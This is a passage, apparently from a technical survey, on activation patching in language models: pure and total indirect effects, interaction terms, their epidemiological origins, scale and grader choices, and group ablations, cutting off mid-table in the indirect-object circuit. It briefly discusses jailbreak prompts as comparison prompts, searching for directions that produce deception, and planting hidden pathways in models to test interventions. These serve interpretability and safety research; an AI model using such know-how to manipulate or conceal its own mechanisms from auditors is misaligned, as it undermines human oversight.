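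PIE is "pure" only in the sense that it measures the component's effect while the bypass has its comparison values, which are no more neutral than its values under the other prompt. If a researcher swaps the roles of the two prompts, the old TIE becomes the new PIE with its sign reversed, while INT stays the same. For example, scores of 0, 1, 1 and 6 become 6, 1, 1 and 0. The total effect is now −6, and denoising attributes −5 of it to the head. Changing the head alone therefore removes most of the behaviour, even though the head seemed to depend on its bypass to produce it.

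The sign of INT is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the sign of PIE. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take a positive INT to mean that the rest of the model amplifies the component's effect, which is right when PIE is positive. But if a head works against the behaviour, with a PIE of −2 and an INT of +1, its TIE is −1, so the bypass has weakened its effect. An effect can even reverse direction, as in a study Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention, in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older ones. Researchers should always report INT together with PIE or TIE, since INT has little meaning by itself.

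For similar reasons, percentages work best when all the parts have the same sign. In *A unification of mediation and interaction*, VanderWeele (2014) gives this as a general condition for reporting proportions of a total effect, and warns that the proportions become unstable when the total is close to zero. With scores of 0, 5, 5 and 6, PIE, PDE and INT are 83%, 83% and −67% of the total. The exact shares sum to 100%, but few readers would understand them without the four scores.

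### How epidemiologists arrived at the split

Epidemiologists often want to know how much of an exposure's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The most common way to estimate the remaining, direct effect was to adjust statistically for that variable. Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced the pure direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, where they showed that this adjustment can give biased results. They also showed that researchers who randomise only the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

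*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines both effects in a way that also works for nonlinear systems. The earlier example of the drug, the headache and the aspirin is Pearl's. For the natural direct effect, each patient receives the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken if he had received it. If the drug corresponds to the target prompt and the aspirin to the component, the natural direct effect is the PDE and the natural indirect effect is the PIE.

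Pearl distinguishes natural effects from controlled effects. For controlled effects, the researcher gives every patient the same dose of aspirin. If a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug works for him only with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero because he takes no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher prescribes aspirin both with and without the drug. Zero and mean ablation resemble controlled effects because the researcher chooses the value. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, mean ablation inserts a value that no input produces, so it does not define a PIE or an INT.

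Pearl's natural effects do not generally sum to the total. He found instead that the total effect of starting treatment equals the indirect effect of starting it minus the direct effect of stopping it. In terms of the four runs:

TE = [*Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a')*] − [*Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a)*]

The second bracket is the direct effect of returning to the comparison prompt while the component keeps its target value. It equals −(PDE + INT), so the interaction is already in Pearl's equation, though not as a separate term. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, traces the awkward mixture of starting and stopping to this interaction. (Plečko prints the interaction term with its sign reversed, and with that sign the parts do not sum to the total.)

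VanderWeele (2013), *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, made the interaction a separate term by splitting the usual indirect effect into a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction. Gao, Li and Luo (2020), in *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators*, write the mediated interaction in terms of four outcomes, using the formula given above for INT.

A year later, VanderWeele split the direct effect as well. One of his examples is a genetic variant associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. The variant could raise the risk of cancer in four ways:

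- It may be harmful even to people who never smoke. This is the controlled direct effect.
- It may make cigarettes more harmful, including those that people would have smoked without the variant. The additional harm from these cigarettes is the reference interaction.
- It may lead people to smoke more, and also make these extra cigarettes more harmful than they would otherwise be. The additional harm from the extra cigarettes is the mediated interaction.
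- The extra cigarettes would do some harm even if the variant did not make them worse. This is the pure indirect effect.

The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction sum to PDE, so the other two parts are the same as in the three-way version. To separate the controlled direct effect from the reference interaction in a network, a researcher runs both prompts with the component fixed at a reference value, such as zero. The difference between the two scores is the controlled direct effect, and subtracting it from PDE gives the reference interaction.

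The two extra runs can reveal a dependence that patching misses. Suppose again that a component gives the same output on every prompt and later layers cannot work without it. Swapping its value between prompts changes nothing, so PIE, TIE and INT are all zero. Setting the component to zero, however, breaks the model on both prompts, so they give the same score. The controlled direct effect is then zero, and the reference interaction equals the total effect.

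Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that mediated interaction, which statisticians have often treated as a nuisance, can provide important clinical information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of INT in networks.

This history has left the field with confusing names. Pearl's natural indirect effect is PIE, whereas Gao and colleagues and Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the same term for TIE:

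| Quantity | Experiment | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| PIE | Denoising | Natural indirect effect in Pearl |
| TIE | Noising | Natural indirect effect in Gao and colleagues and Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
| PDE | Noising, compared with the comparison run | Natural direct effect in Pearl and Gao and colleagues |
| INT | All four runs | Mediated interaction in VanderWeele |

Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, avoids the problem by defining one indirect effect for each treatment condition. The two effects are equal, and the name does not matter, when treatment and mediator do not interact, as in the linear models researchers traditionally used. When a paper on a hazardous behaviour reports a "natural indirect effect", the reader has to check which prompt the model ran on.

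### Runs that no patient could undergo

A clinical trial can observe *Y(a)* and *Y(a')* by giving some patients the drug and others none. In a crossover trial, each patient spends time in both conditions. But *Y(a', M(a))* requires an untreated patient to take as much aspirin as he would if treated. Pearl notes that the only way to find out this amount is to treat the patient, which means he is no longer untreated.

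Statisticians therefore combine averages from different groups. To estimate PIE, they find how well untreated patients recover at each dose of aspirin, and how the drug changes the proportion of patients who take each dose. This relies on cross-world independence, the assumption that, among patients with the same measured characteristics, the amount of aspirin someone would take with the drug is unrelated to how they would respond to a given dose without it. The two "worlds" are taking the drug and not taking it, and no patient can be in both at once. Fu concludes that no experimental design can satisfy the assumption.

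An invented example shows what happens when it fails. Half of the patients take aspirin only if given the drug, and aspirin alone does not help them. The other half never take aspirin, although it would cure them. The true PIE is zero, because nobody who would benefit from aspirin alone takes it because of the drug. But a statistician who gives aspirin to randomly chosen patients who have not had the drug finds that it cures 50% of them. A separate trial shows that the drug raises aspirin use by 50 percentage points. Multiplying the cure rate by the rise in aspirin use gives a PIE of 25%.

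A researcher studying a network does not need the assumption, because denoising gives her *Y(a', M(a))* directly. She computes PIE, TIE and INT for each pair of prompts before averaging.

Another obstacle in medicine is a variable that affects the outcome both through the mediator and by other routes. Suppose the drug keeps patients awake, and lack of sleep slows their recovery and also gives them headaches, for which they take aspirin. To isolate the route through aspirin, lack of sleep would have to take its value under treatment where it affects aspirin use, and its value without treatment where it affects recovery directly. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who gives one account and then withdraws it. Gao and colleagues explain that data cannot identify a quantity that requires a variable to have two values at once. VanderWeele's assumptions rule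 out such variables.

A transformer has recanting witnesses at every layer, because the residual stream before a layer feeds the layer's heads and also continues past them. During denoising, the inserted output comes from a head that read the target prompt's stream, while the stream that passes around the head has its comparison values. The researcher obtains the two values from separate runs, so the recanting witness does not prevent the measurement.

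It does mean that she has to choose a state for the rest of the stream, and the choice may affect the score. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suspect, because of this structure, that noising does not isolate a component's contribution. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the structure alone does not produce an interaction. If later layers only added their inputs, INT would be zero despite the recanting witness.

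All four runs can be carried out, but they may not be equally realistic. A patched run combines activity from two prompts, and the model may never produce that combination on any single prompt. The score is exact for the combination tested, but it may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Interaction as curvature

Whether a component and its bypass interact depends on what later layers do with their sum. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive an exact expression for this. Let *z'* be the residual stream just after the component has added its output, in a run of the comparison prompt. Moving to the target prompt changes the component's output by δ_M = *M(a)* − *M(a')* and changes everything else in the stream by δ_B. The stream then has these values in the four runs:

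| Score | Residual stream |
|---|---|
| *Y(a')* | *z'* |
| *Y(a', M(a))* | *z'* + δ_M |
| *Y(a, M(a'))* | *z'* + δ_B |
| *Y(a)* | *z'* + δ_M + δ_B |

These are the corners of a parallelogram. Let Ψ be the function by which the later layers turn the stream into the behaviour measure. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let *g(s, t)* = Ψ(*z'* + *s*δ_M + *t*δ_B), where *s* and *t* go from 0 to 1. Here *s* is how far the component has moved towards its target value, and *t* is how far the bypass has moved. INT is TIE minus PIE, or [*g*(1, 1) − *g*(0, 1)] − [*g*(1, 0) − *g*(0, 0)].
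2. Each bracket is the change in *g* as *s* goes from 0 to 1, so it equals the integral of the slope ∂*g*/∂*s*. INT is therefore the integral over *s* of the slope at *t* = 1 minus the slope at *t* = 0.
3. That difference in slope is itself the integral over *t* of the rate at which the slope changes. This gives INT = ∫∫ ∂²*g*/∂*s*∂*t* d*t* d*s*, with both integrals from 0 to 1.
4. By the chain rule, ∂²*g*/∂*s*∂*t* = δ_Mᵀ ∇²Ψ δ_B. The two changes δ_M and δ_B are constant, so they come out of the integral.

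The result is

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the average of ∇²Ψ over the parallelogram. ∇²Ψ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* indicates how much the sensitivity of *Y* to the *i*th number in the stream changes as the *j*th number increases. So δ_M describes how the component's output differs between the prompts, δ_B does the same for the bypass, and H describes how much a change in one part of the stream alters the effect of a change in another.

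A stream of just two numbers, *u* and *v*, can reproduce the earlier scores. Both start at 0. The component raises *u* by 2, and the bypass raises *v* by 2. If Ψ = *u*/2 + *v*/2 + *uv*, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 6. The relevant entry of H is 1, so INT = 2 × 1 × 2 = +4. If Ψ = 5*u*/2 + 5*v*/2 − *uv*, the scores are 0, 5, 5 and 6, the entry is −1, and INT is −4. The component writes the same thing in both cases, so a researcher could not tell them apart by inspecting its output.

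The formula also gives an upper bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the maximum of ‖∇²Ψ‖ over the parallelogram)

Here ‖δ_M‖ and ‖δ_B‖ are the lengths of the two changes, and ‖∇²Ψ‖ is the strongest curvature in any direction at a given point. A large interaction therefore requires a large change in the component, a large change in the bypass, or strong curvature. These conditions don't guarantee a large interaction, because the changes may lie in directions that later layers process separately.

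Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that INT is exactly zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if Ψ is additively separable on the parallelogram, so that changing the component has the same effect at every value of the bypass. A separable Ψ can still be curved, as *u*² + *v*² is. INT can also be zero when neither condition holds, if positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram cancels negative curvature in another.

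Curvature causes an interaction most readily when the component and the bypass write in the same direction. Suppose each adds 5 to a signal, and a later layer caps the signal at 6. The score is 0 with neither contribution, 5 with either one alone, and 6 with both, because either one alone brings the signal close to the cap. If the later layer instead responds weakly until the signal is strong, INT is positive.

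The curvature formula requires Ψ to be smooth. The usual parts of modern transformers are smooth, but the hard limit in this example is not. The four-run definition of INT still applies to it. A signal with a hard limit is piecewise affine, meaning it is made up of flat pieces, yet INT in this example is −4, so being piecewise affine is not enough to make INT vanish. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give this as the reason INT vanishes in Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from short programs, but their argument works only if all four runs fall on the same flat piece. If INT is nevertheless small in most Tracr models, as they report, then a patching method that does well on benchmarks built from them has not been tested on much interaction.

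When the two prompts are very similar, δ_M and δ_B tend to be short, so by the bound INT tends to be small. In measurements on six heads of GPT-2, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that INT grew in proportion to the distance between the inserted value and the original one. They use this to explain why the effects of attention heads on gender bias roughly added up in Vig and colleagues' study, where the prompts differed by only one word. This explanation is plausible for the heads but incomplete, because the effects of neurons in the same study were far from additive on prompts that also differed by one word. Some of that gap may come from the ratio scale.

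Making the changes smaller reduces INT faster than it reduces the other parts. In the two-number example with INT = +4, halving both changes gives scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 2. PIE falls by half, from 1 to 0.5, while INT falls from 4 to 1. The component's share of the total effect falls from 5/6 to 3/4 under noising and rises from 1/6 to 1/4 under denoising, although Ψ is the same. A small INT on closely matched prompts is therefore weak evidence that the component will act independently on prompts that differ more.

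## Choosing the comparison prompt, the replacement value and the scale

Before running an experiment, a researcher has to choose a comparison prompt, a value to insert into the component, and a scale for the behaviour measure. Each choice affects the size of the interaction, and the choice of scale can also reverse its sign. Two researchers can therefore report quite different interactions for the same component without either making a mistake.

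### Close and distant comparison prompts

If interactions are negligible, noising and denoising should rank components in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head in a model twice, by average PIE and by average TIE, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Change in the comparison prompt | Rank correlation |
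|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | GPT-2 small | One noun changes number | 0.996 |
| Completing a sentence with a name | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | One word changes | 0.603 |
| Completing a year with a later one | GPT-2 small | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
| Completing a sentence with a name | GPT-2 small | New names, none of them repeated | 0.509 |
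| Completing a sentence with a name | GPT-2 medium | New names, none of them repeated | 0.15 |
| Completing a year with a later one | GPT-2 XL | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.10 |

The fairest comparison is between the two name-completion rows for GPT-2 small, because only the comparison prompt differs. The other rows also differ in task or model, so they are weaker evidence that close prompts cause the agreement. Under the curvature formula, closeness depends on how far the change in prompt moves the activity of the component and its bypass. Counting changed words does not measure this, since the year prompts differ by only two digits.

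These correlations are only a rough guide to the size of the interaction. Most heads barely affect a given task, so their order is nearly arbitrary, which may partly explain a low correlation. A high correlation does not prove that INT is small either, because an interaction that halved every head's effect would leave their order unchanged. But some of the disagreement does involve important heads. L5H5, a head in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, has a PIE of 0.020 and a TIE of 1.082 on the prompts with new names, so it ranks 19th under denoising and second under noising.

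L5H5 also shows how a close pair of prompts can hide a whole mechanism. It is one of four induction heads in the name-completion circuit, which help the model detect that a name has occurred before. When the two names trade places, one name still occurs twice in each prompt, so the output of these heads presumably changes little and swapping it has little effect. Noising then leaves all four out of the top 26, which is the size of the known circuit. A researcher who used only this pair would find that noising and denoising agreed well, but would miss heads that the model needs.

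*When Models Decide and When They Bind* makes the general point that the comparison prompt essentially defines the task under study. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) concerns multiple-choice questions, and its experiments use one comparison prompt that changes the letter of the correct answer and another that changes its content. The same applies to hazardous behaviour. Suppose the target prompt is a harmful request inside a jailbreak, and the model complies:

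| Comparison prompt | Components that a swap can identify |
|---|---|
| The same request without the jailbreak | Those that respond to the jailbreak |
| A harmless request inside the same jailbreak | Those that respond to the harmful content |
| An unrelated, harmless question | Both of these, and those that respond to topic, length or tone |

A component that scores zero with one comparison prompt may be decisive with another. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for finding components, and a wide range of prompts for confirming that none were missed. For interactions, it makes sense to use at least one close and one distant comparison prompt and report INT for each. The close one is easier to interpret, but the distant one is more likely to expose a dependence on the bypass.

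Different prompts will often give different lists of components, which is easy to overinterpret. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, yet a core shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Even repeated extractions with equally common tokens gave different circuits. So if a head appears on the list for one type of harmful request but not another, the model may still process both in the same way. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is a better way to find out than comparing the lists.

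The choice of model also affects whether there are interactions to find. Researchers often test patching methods on compiled Tracr models because they know what each component does. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was zero, to within rounding error, for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can therefore arise only if an operation combines the component's output with something else that differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Tests of whether a method handles interactions should use the 30 programs that have them.

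### Zeros, averages and values from other prompts

Setting a component's output to zero is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. The output may never be near zero in ordinary use, and later layers may depend on that. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to replace the output with its average over a dataset.

The average depends on the dataset, though. Suppose a component's output is 10 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and later layers produce the harmful behaviour whenever the output exceeds 4. If 1% of the prompts in the dataset are harmful, the average is 0.1, and replacing the output with it stops the behaviour. If half of them are harmful, the average is 5, and the behaviour continues. A researcher with the second dataset would wrongly conclude that the behaviour does not depend on the component.

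A value from a matched prompt avoids this problem and is one the component really takes. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The data for these models already contain matched pairs, since each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. The library's guidance is to use zero ablation when no such pair is available.

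Instead of writing a comparison prompt, some researchers have added random noise to the vectors of the important words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the words by similar ones. When they looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was two to five times as large with noise. In the name-completion task, noise made one head appear to hinder the correct answer, although earlier work had found that the head helps. They suspect, on tentative evidence, that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, and they recommend replacing words instead. A sharp peak in a plot of patching effects may therefore depend on how the researcher corrupted the prompt.

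### States the model never enters

Even a value from a real prompt can put the model into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers whose natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the edge. A researcher who combines the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also tested three popular methods on real models, and all three produced activity that differed from the natural distribution.

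Differences between natural activations and those produced by an intervention are often harmless, because later layers may ignore them. The danger is that the intervention activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a unit adds the first two numbers of a vector, subtracts the other two, and is active only if the result is positive. For the class A vector (1, 0, 1, 0) the result is 0, and for the class B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) it is −1. The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the result is 0.5. The network then classifies the vector as A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that is never active on natural inputs.

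Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a related illusion for directions in 2023. Suppose one number in the stream is 1 on the target prompt and 0 on the comparison prompt, but has no effect on later layers. A second number strongly affects the output but is always 0. Neither number makes the outputs differ between the prompts. A researcher then runs the comparison prompt and patches in the target prompt's value along the direction that weights both numbers equally. The patch spreads the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 0) over both numbers, giving (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0. The direction therefore seems to control the behaviour, although the model never uses it that way.

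Other researchers disputed how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026) investigated the question in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all test prompts, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find which interventions had depended on them. Measuring how far the patched activity was from natural activity failed to detect these interventions. On a task about pronouns, the patched activity was usually closer to natural activity when an intervention succeeded through a planted pathway than when it succeeded genuinely.

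A better test restricted later neurons to their usual range, meaning the range they have in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. It worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside that range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. That is reassuring, but the test caught no more than 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept every neuron within range, so such pathways could be common and go undetected.

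The risk is higher when a researcher uses an optimiser to search for a direction, because an optimiser selects whatever changes the output, whether or not the model normally uses it. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways pushed neurons outside their range, 81–100% of the successes from such a search relied mainly on those pathways. A researcher who claims that a direction produces deception should therefore say how she found it and, if she used an optimiser, provide evidence beyond a successful patch.

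Hidden pathways can also affect INT, because denoising and noising each create a mixed state. If either state activates a hidden pathway, the four runs will show an interaction that never occurs in ordinary use. Conversely, an intervention can appear safe on the tested prompts but change the model's behaviour in other contexts. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activity from its natural distribution and repeating the experiment in different contexts.

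### Log-odds and probabilities

Suppose only two components, A and B, differ in activity between the target and comparison prompts, so B accounts for everything that changes in A's bypass. Each adds 2 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a harmful answer to the probability of any other answer.

| Components with target values | Log-odds | Probability |
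|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 1.8% |
| A only | −2 | 11.9% |
| B only | −2 | 11.9% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

In log-odds, INT = 0 − (−2) − (−2) + (−4) = 0, so the components act independently. In probability, INT = 50 − 11.9 − 11.9 + 1.8 = 28 percentage points, although the network is the same. A's measured effect is 10.1 points with denoising and 38.1 with noising. The same increase in log-odds changes a probability little near 0 and much more near 50%.

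The interaction in probability also depends on the log-odds with neither component. If the log-odds are 0 with neither component, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, the probabilities are 50%, 88.1% and 98.2%, and INT is −28 points. In the original example, each component alone multiplies the probability by 6.6, so two independent factors would multiply it by 44, but together they multiply it by only 28. The four runs in that example therefore show no interaction in log-odds, a positive one in probability and a negative one in ratios.

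Medicine has the same ambiguity. In Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical cancer rates, drinking triples the rate among both smokers and non-smokers, so smoking and drinking do not interact on a ratio scale. But together they cause 6 more cases than the sum of their separate effects, which is an interaction on an additive scale.

The right scale depends on the safety question:

- How much harm would an edit prevent? Probability is best, because it gives the expected number of harmful answers. With a million such requests, removing A's target value would reduce harmful answers from 500,000 to about 119,000.
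- Do two components influence each other inside the network? Log-odds, or a logit difference, are better. The last step of the model converts logits to probabilities, and this conversion alone can create an interaction between components that have nothing to do with each other.
- How much does a component multiply a very small risk? Here ratios are useful, but they should come with the probabilities, since a tenfold increase in a negligible risk may still be negligible.

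Some interactions appear on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. This happens when a component raises the behaviour in one state of the bypass and lowers it in the other, or when it has an effect in only one state. L9H6, one of the name-completion heads, comes close to a real example. On average, its target value raises the correct name's lead by 1.085 under denoising but lowers it by 0.473 under noising. A reversal like this is stronger evidence of an interaction than a large INT whose effects have the same sign.

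The scale also affects which components a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda observed that measuring probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. If an answer's probability is already close to zero, such a component cannot lower it much further, but it can still lower the logit. When they replaced words in the name-completion prompts, they found one of the two heads known to work against the correct name using probability, and both using the logit difference. This matters for safety because a component that works against a harmful answer may be what keeps the model from giving it.

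### Long answers, rare events and graders

Most of these experiments measure a single word, but a hazardous behaviour such as deception may extend over hundreds. If the model writes its answer freely, the patched and unpatched runs may produce different words, and from then on they are processing different texts. It is then hard to tell how much of the later difference comes from the patch and how much from the words already written.

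*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) keeps the answer fixed, so its method needs no random sampling. The researchers fed the same answer to a model after two different prompts, swapped activity at matching positions in the answer, and measured how much of the difference between the model's predictions disappeared. Patching two groups of influential words together removed 16.2% of the difference in one model and 19.3% in another. However, the probability of one answer is not the probability of harm, because a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many wordings.

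Sampling answers measures harm more directly, but it takes many samples when the behaviour is rare. INT combines four estimates, and the random error in each adds to its uncertainty. Suppose the true probabilities of a harmful answer are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.6%, so that INT is 0.3 percentage points. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.1 points, a researcher needs about 11,000 independent answers in each of the four conditions, or 44,000 for one component and one pair of prompts. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 3.2 million answers. She could instead choose prompts that produce the behaviour more often, but the results may not apply to the rare cases that concern her.

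If another language model or a person grades each answer as either harmful or not, the threshold can create an interaction. For example, suppose an answer's true harmfulness is 0 with neither component, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, so the effects add up. A grader who objects to anything above 3 gives verdicts of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for an INT of +1. A stricter grader who objects to anything above 1 gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, for an INT of −1. It is therefore worth recording a graded score, or at least repeating the analysis with several thresholds.

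Grader errors matter less if the rates of false alarms and missed cases are the same in all four conditions. False alarms then cancel out, and the errors only shrink the measured interaction. With 5% false alarms and 20% missed cases, the measured INT in probability is 75% of the true one. But patched models sometimes write garbled text, and if the grader tends to label this harmless, the error rates will differ between conditions. The researcher should check a sample of verdicts from each condition by hand.

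### Variation between prompts

An average effect can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies widely between prompt pairs, as it does for most heads in the name-completion circuit. L10H0, for instance, has an average PIE of 0.821, with a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.065 because Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.05 between pairs. If the effects are normally distributed, the head works against the correct name on about a fifth of the pairs.

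More prompts would narrow the confidence interval but leave this variation unchanged. An auditor who wants to know whether a component will matter on the next harmful request needs the spread of its effects, and ideally an explanation of it. Sometimes the effects vary because the test set mixes several kinds of prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which circuits for individual name-completion prompts fell into a few families, apparently because the sentence templates differed. For harmful requests, a researcher could compare results by topic, language and type of jailbreak.

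She should calculate INT for each prompt pair on her chosen scale before averaging, because average log-odds can't be converted into average probabilities. For example, two prompts with log-odds of −4 and 4 have an average of 0, as do two prompts that both have log-odds of 0. The average probability is 50% in both cases, but adding 2 to each prompt's log-odds raises it to 56% in the first case and 88% in the second.

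## Testing components in groups

Developers who act on patching scores seldom change only one component. They might rank the heads, disable the top ten together, and expect the behaviour to weaken by the sum of the ten scores. That sum can be badly wrong. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, and found that disabling any one MLP block after the first made little difference. When they disabled all eleven at once, the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from about 3.6 to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name on average.

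### From pairs to larger groups

The simplest group is a pair. GPT-2 small tends to complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year after 1732. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this tendency as the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the other endings. They removed an MLP block by replacing its output with the block's average output over prompts whose first year ends in 01.

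| Blocks removed | Fall in the measure |
|---|---|
| MLP1 (the second block) | 0.374 |
| MLP2 (the third block) | 0.517 |
| Both | 1.107 |

The separate falls add up to 0.891, so the single scores leave out 0.216 of the joint effect. This remainder is the pair's cross-interaction (xINT):

xINT(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

It is also the amount by which each component's effect grows when the other is removed. The effect of removing MLP1 is 0.374 with MLP2 in place and 1.107 − 0.517 = 0.590 without it, a difference of 0.216.

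Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this to groups of any size. Let *Y(R)* be the behaviour measure when the researcher runs the target prompt and gives every component in the set R its comparison value. *Y(∅)* is the ordinary run, with nothing removed. For any set of components S:

*Y(∅)* − *Y(S)* = (the sum of TIE over every component in S) + (the sum of xINT over every group T of two or more components in S)

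where

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) *Y(R)*, with the sum over every subset R of T, including the empty set and T itself

For a pair, the definition gives *Y(A)* + *Y(B)* − *Y(A, B)* − *Y(∅)*, which is the same as the formula above. The proof works by adding up the coefficients of each *Y* term on the right-hand side. With three components A, B and C, *Y(A)* gets −1 from TIE(A), +1 each from xINT(A, B) and xINT(A, C), and −1 from xINT(A, B, C), for a total of 0. The terms for every other run with only some of the components removed cancel in the same way, which leaves *Y(∅)* − *Y(A, B, C)*.

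The theorem is an identity, so it holds for every model and cannot be used to predict a joint effect from single scores. Researchers have to measure the cross-interactions, and there are usually too many to measure them all. Even 26 components form about 67 million groups of two or more, so researchers have to sample the groups or choose which ones to test.

Testing every pair may not be enough either. Suppose any one of three components can produce a behaviour with a score of 1 on its own. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every TIE and every pairwise xINT is 0, but removing all three stops the behaviour, so the three-way xINT is +1. If the behaviour instead needs all three components, each TIE is 1 and each pairwise xINT is −1. The three-way xINT is still +1, because the terms must sum to the effect of removing all three components, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The sign of the three-way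 xINT therefore does not show whether the components can replace one another or are all needed.

Pairwise terms are more informative. Earlier researchers had described the first four MLP blocks in the year task mostly as a chain, with later blocks using the output of earlier ones. If an early block in a chain is removed, the later ones lose input, so removing one of them as well has less effect and xINT should be negative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this for MLP0 with each of the next three blocks (−0.286, −0.391 and −0.361) and, weakly, for MLP1 with MLP3 (−0.039). But MLP2 had a positive xINT with both MLP1 (+0.216) and MLP3 (+0.134), so they infer that its function overlaps with theirs. All six signs stayed the same when they inserted values from individual comparison prompts instead of averages. The inference is plausible, although two blocks with different functions could also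 have a positive xINT if a later layer's response to them levels off.

### Why redundancy changes sign

INT and xINT both measure interaction, but redundancy usually makes INT negative and xINT positive. For example, the head discussed earlier, with scores of 0, 5, 5 and 6, is largely redundant with its bypass and has an INT of −4. If we treat the whole bypass as a second component, removing either the head or the bypass alone lowers the score by 1, while removing both lowers it by 6, so xINT is 6 − 1 − 1 = +4.

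The two numbers are exact opposites whenever components A and B together make up the whole route from the prompt to the output, because both come from the same four runs:

| Run in the formula for xINT | Same run in the formula for INT |
|---|---|
| *Y(∅)* | *Y(a)* |
| *Y(A)* | *Y(a, M(a'))* |
| *Y(B)* | *Y(a', M(a))* |
| *Y(A, B)* | *Y(a')* |

Here A is the component *M*, and B is its bypass. Substituting the right-hand column into the formula for a pair gives

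xINT = *Y(a, M(a'))* + *Y(a', M(a))* − *Y(a')* − *Y(a)* = −INT

INT is how much A's effect grows when B gains its target values, and xINT is how much it grows when B loses them. A "positive interaction" in a paper could be either, so readers need to check which one it is.

The equation does not hold when B is only part of the bypass, for example when A and B are two of 144 heads. INT then compares A's effect in two states of everything in the network except A, whereas xINT compares it in two states of B alone, with the rest of the network responding to the target prompt. Either number can therefore be positive, negative or zero, regardless of the other's value.

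### The indirect-object circuit

The name-completion task best illustrates these quantities in a real model because Wang and colleagues worked out its circuit partly by removing heads in groups. They call the task indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct completion is the indirect object, Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and preferred it 99.3% of the time.

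Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of patching in which a head's new value reaches only the later components that the researcher selects. They first found the heads that write a name directly to the output, then the heads that direct those heads' attention, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
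|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
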